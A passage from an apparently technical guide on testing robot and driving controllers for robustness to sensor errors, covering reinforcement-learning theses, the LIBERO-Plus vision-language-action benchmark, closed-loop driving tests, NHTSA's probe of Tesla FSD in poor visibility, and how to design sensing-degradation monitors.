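The results agree with the analysis of the cart on a rail, where an error's duration mattered more than its size. The policies trained against an adversary were no more robust to wrong readings, probably because that adversary applied forces and did not change the readings. The benchmark covers lasting errors, but they follow a fixed schedule regardless of the state.

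The scoring divided the total by the length of the run, and Glossop found that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly. Other testers should avoid this flaw and count falls separately.

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft (Rodić, 2025), has a different flaw. Its robustness score divides the average return by the return with exact readings, which favours policies that are poor to begin with. Rodić tested PPO on a similar pole-balancing task with independent Gaussian noise of up to 0.5 on every reading, using 100 episodes per noise level and five training runs. For the pole's angle, 0.5 radians is 29 degrees, more than twice the tilt at which the task ends, so the upper levels are hardly realistic. The standard policy's return fell from nearly 500 with exact readings to about 160 at the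 highest noise level. A policy with memory scored about 230 points lower than the standard policy with exact readings and 130 higher at the highest noise level. It ranked first on the robustness score, although its return was lower than the standard policy's at every noise level up to 0.3.

In Glossop's tests, policies trained with noisy observations earned almost no reward, while Rodić found that such training made PPO more robust. The two studies used different rewards and training lengths, and neither establishes whether training with noise would help another robot. A builder who trains with noise should run the same tests on a policy trained without it.

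### Robot models with altered images

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers usually train it on recorded demonstrations. It has no separate module for locating objects, so a blurred image or a moved camera affects its actions directly.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on a simulated robot arm. They started from LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks on which the best models succeed more than 97% of the time, and generated 10,030 altered versions. Each version changes one of seven factors, such as the lighting, the arm's starting pose or the wording of the instruction. Two of the factors matter most here:

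- *Camera viewpoint*: the external camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- *Sensor noise*: the images suffer motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass, at five strengths.

*DIVA* (2026) describes the official procedure. The model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each version once, including 1,599 with altered viewpoints and 1,601 with sensor noise.

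Researchers have since tested newer models on the same benchmark, including MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), w²VLA from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (October 2026). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Original tasks | Camera viewpoint | Sensor noise | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
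| UniVLA (2025) | 95.2 | 1.8 | 21.2 | 69.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 79.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 88.7 |
| The same without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 49.9 | 76.8 |
| MCF-Proto (2026) | – | 69.7 | 84.0 | 98.3 |
| w²VLA (2026) | 88.6 | 9.8 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | – | 86.8 |

Newer models tolerate degraded images quite well, but a moved camera is still a serious problem. Tolerance to one is largely separate from tolerance to the other. For example, sensor noise lowers w²VLA's score by half a point, while a changed viewpoint lowers it by 79 points. *ΔWAM* reports that even its best competitor succeeded in only about 76% of the viewpoint tests.

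Small differences in such tables are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Under sensor noise, w²VLA scores 88.1%, which is 1.4 points above π0.5, another recent model. With about 1,600 attempts each, chance alone could easily produce that gap, and the attempts are not fully independent because all are variations on 40 tasks.

Much of the tolerance comes from the wrist camera, which moves with the arm and has a close view of the object. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's image with black, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. The viewpoint test moves only the external camera, so a wrist camera knocked out of position needs a separate test.

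Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered images, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered viewpoints and from 78.6% to 89.3% with sensor noise. However, the same program generated the changes for both training and testing. The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees, and the types of noise were the same but with different settings. The improvement shows that the model can learn to handle a known range of viewpoints, which is useful to a builder who knows roughly where the camera might end up, but it is not evidence that the model tolerates changes outside that range.

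The researchers also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per combination. If two changes act independently, each should reduce the success rate by the same factor as it does alone:

expected rate = rate with A × rate with B / rate with neither

The rates in the table predict a rate of 56.4 × 75.8 / 97.1 = 44% for a new viewpoint combined with sensor noise. The measured rates for pairs were consistently lower than predicted. The same formula is useful in step 4 of the test sequence, where a result far below the prediction means that separate tests are a poor guide to how the controller performs when several problems occur at once.

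LIBERO-Plus covers lasting errors in one sense, since a moved camera stays moved for the whole attempt. But its motion blur doesn't depend on how fast the arm moves, and it has no delays, missing frames or slow drift. Its success rates also don't predict those in a workshop, because Fei and colleagues removed task versions that most models solved, and many of the viewpoint changes are far larger than the few degrees that a knock to the camera might cause.

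### Driving with injected errors

A driving test has to be *closed-loop*, meaning the policy's actions determine what it observes next. On a recorded drive, a policy that brakes too late never gets closer to the car ahead than the original driver did.

Rodić also tested PPO in Highway-env, a simple simulator in which the policy chooses when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. As noise on the observed positions and speeds rose to 0.5, the return of the standard policy fell from about 30 to 10, while a policy trained with noise kept a return above 18. The errors were again independent at each step, so cars never disappeared from the observations for a second or lost their speed estimates. The Apollo experiments are more realistic in this respect because they include persistent misses and lost tracks.

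Randomly timed misses are an inefficient test because they rarely coincide with a dangerous moment. The persistent detector in the earlier example starts a miss of ten frames or more every 37 seconds, and a pedestrian might need only four seconds to cross the car's lane. A more thorough test runs the same scene repeatedly, starting a one-second miss a tenth of a second later each time. For a ten-second approach, this takes about 100 runs and shows which start times lead to a collision. The builder can then use the measured frequency of misses to estimate how often such collisions would happen. The same method works for a lost speed estimate or for an object whose class keeps changing, as happened before the Tempe crash.

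### Noticing degraded sensing in service

No test covers every condition, so a machine in use also needs a *monitor*, software that detects when its sensing has degraded. The largest public case in which such a monitor has been questioned involves Tesla. The company's driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

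The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, with six more incidents still to analyse.

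In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The agency has raised these concerns but has not yet found a defect. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars drove in similar glare or fog, so the nine crashes don't give a failure rate.

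The agency's list of questions is a good template for testing any monitor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks Tesla for:

- the time from when glare or fog first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from there until the alert and any disengagement
- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
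- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September. As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall.

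A rough calculation shows why the alert's timing matters. If a car travels at 25 m/s and its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to an alert, the car covers 62 metres in that time and another 45 while braking at 7 m/s², so the alert has to come at least 107 metres before a stationary vehicle. If glare has cut the camera's range to 60 metres, an alert that waits for the camera to detect the vehicle comes too late. The monitor has to respond to the glare itself, and the car would have to slow to about 16 m/s for a driver alerted 60 metres from the vehicle to stop in time.

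False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of minutes, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those minutes and 2% of the others. Then only 31% of its alarms are real, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A robot without a driver can tolerate more false alarms if its response is mild, such as walking more slowly.

Detecting slower faults, such as a loosening mount or a dirty lens, requires statistics over many readings. The monitor can measure each reading's distance from the Kalman filter's prediction in standard deviations, then average the squares of those distances. If the filter's assumptions are right, the average over 1,000 independent readings should be within about 0.1 of 1, so a value of 1.2 is a clear warning even if no single reading looks suspicious. As with the bent camera mount, though, the filter may already have absorbed the error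 into its estimate.

The monitor should run during all the earlier tests, with its alarms in the same log as the failures. The builder can then look for injected faults that made the policy fail with no alarm, or with an alarm too late to act on. Any such fault is a reason to hold back deployment, even if the policy's overall failure rate is within the limit.
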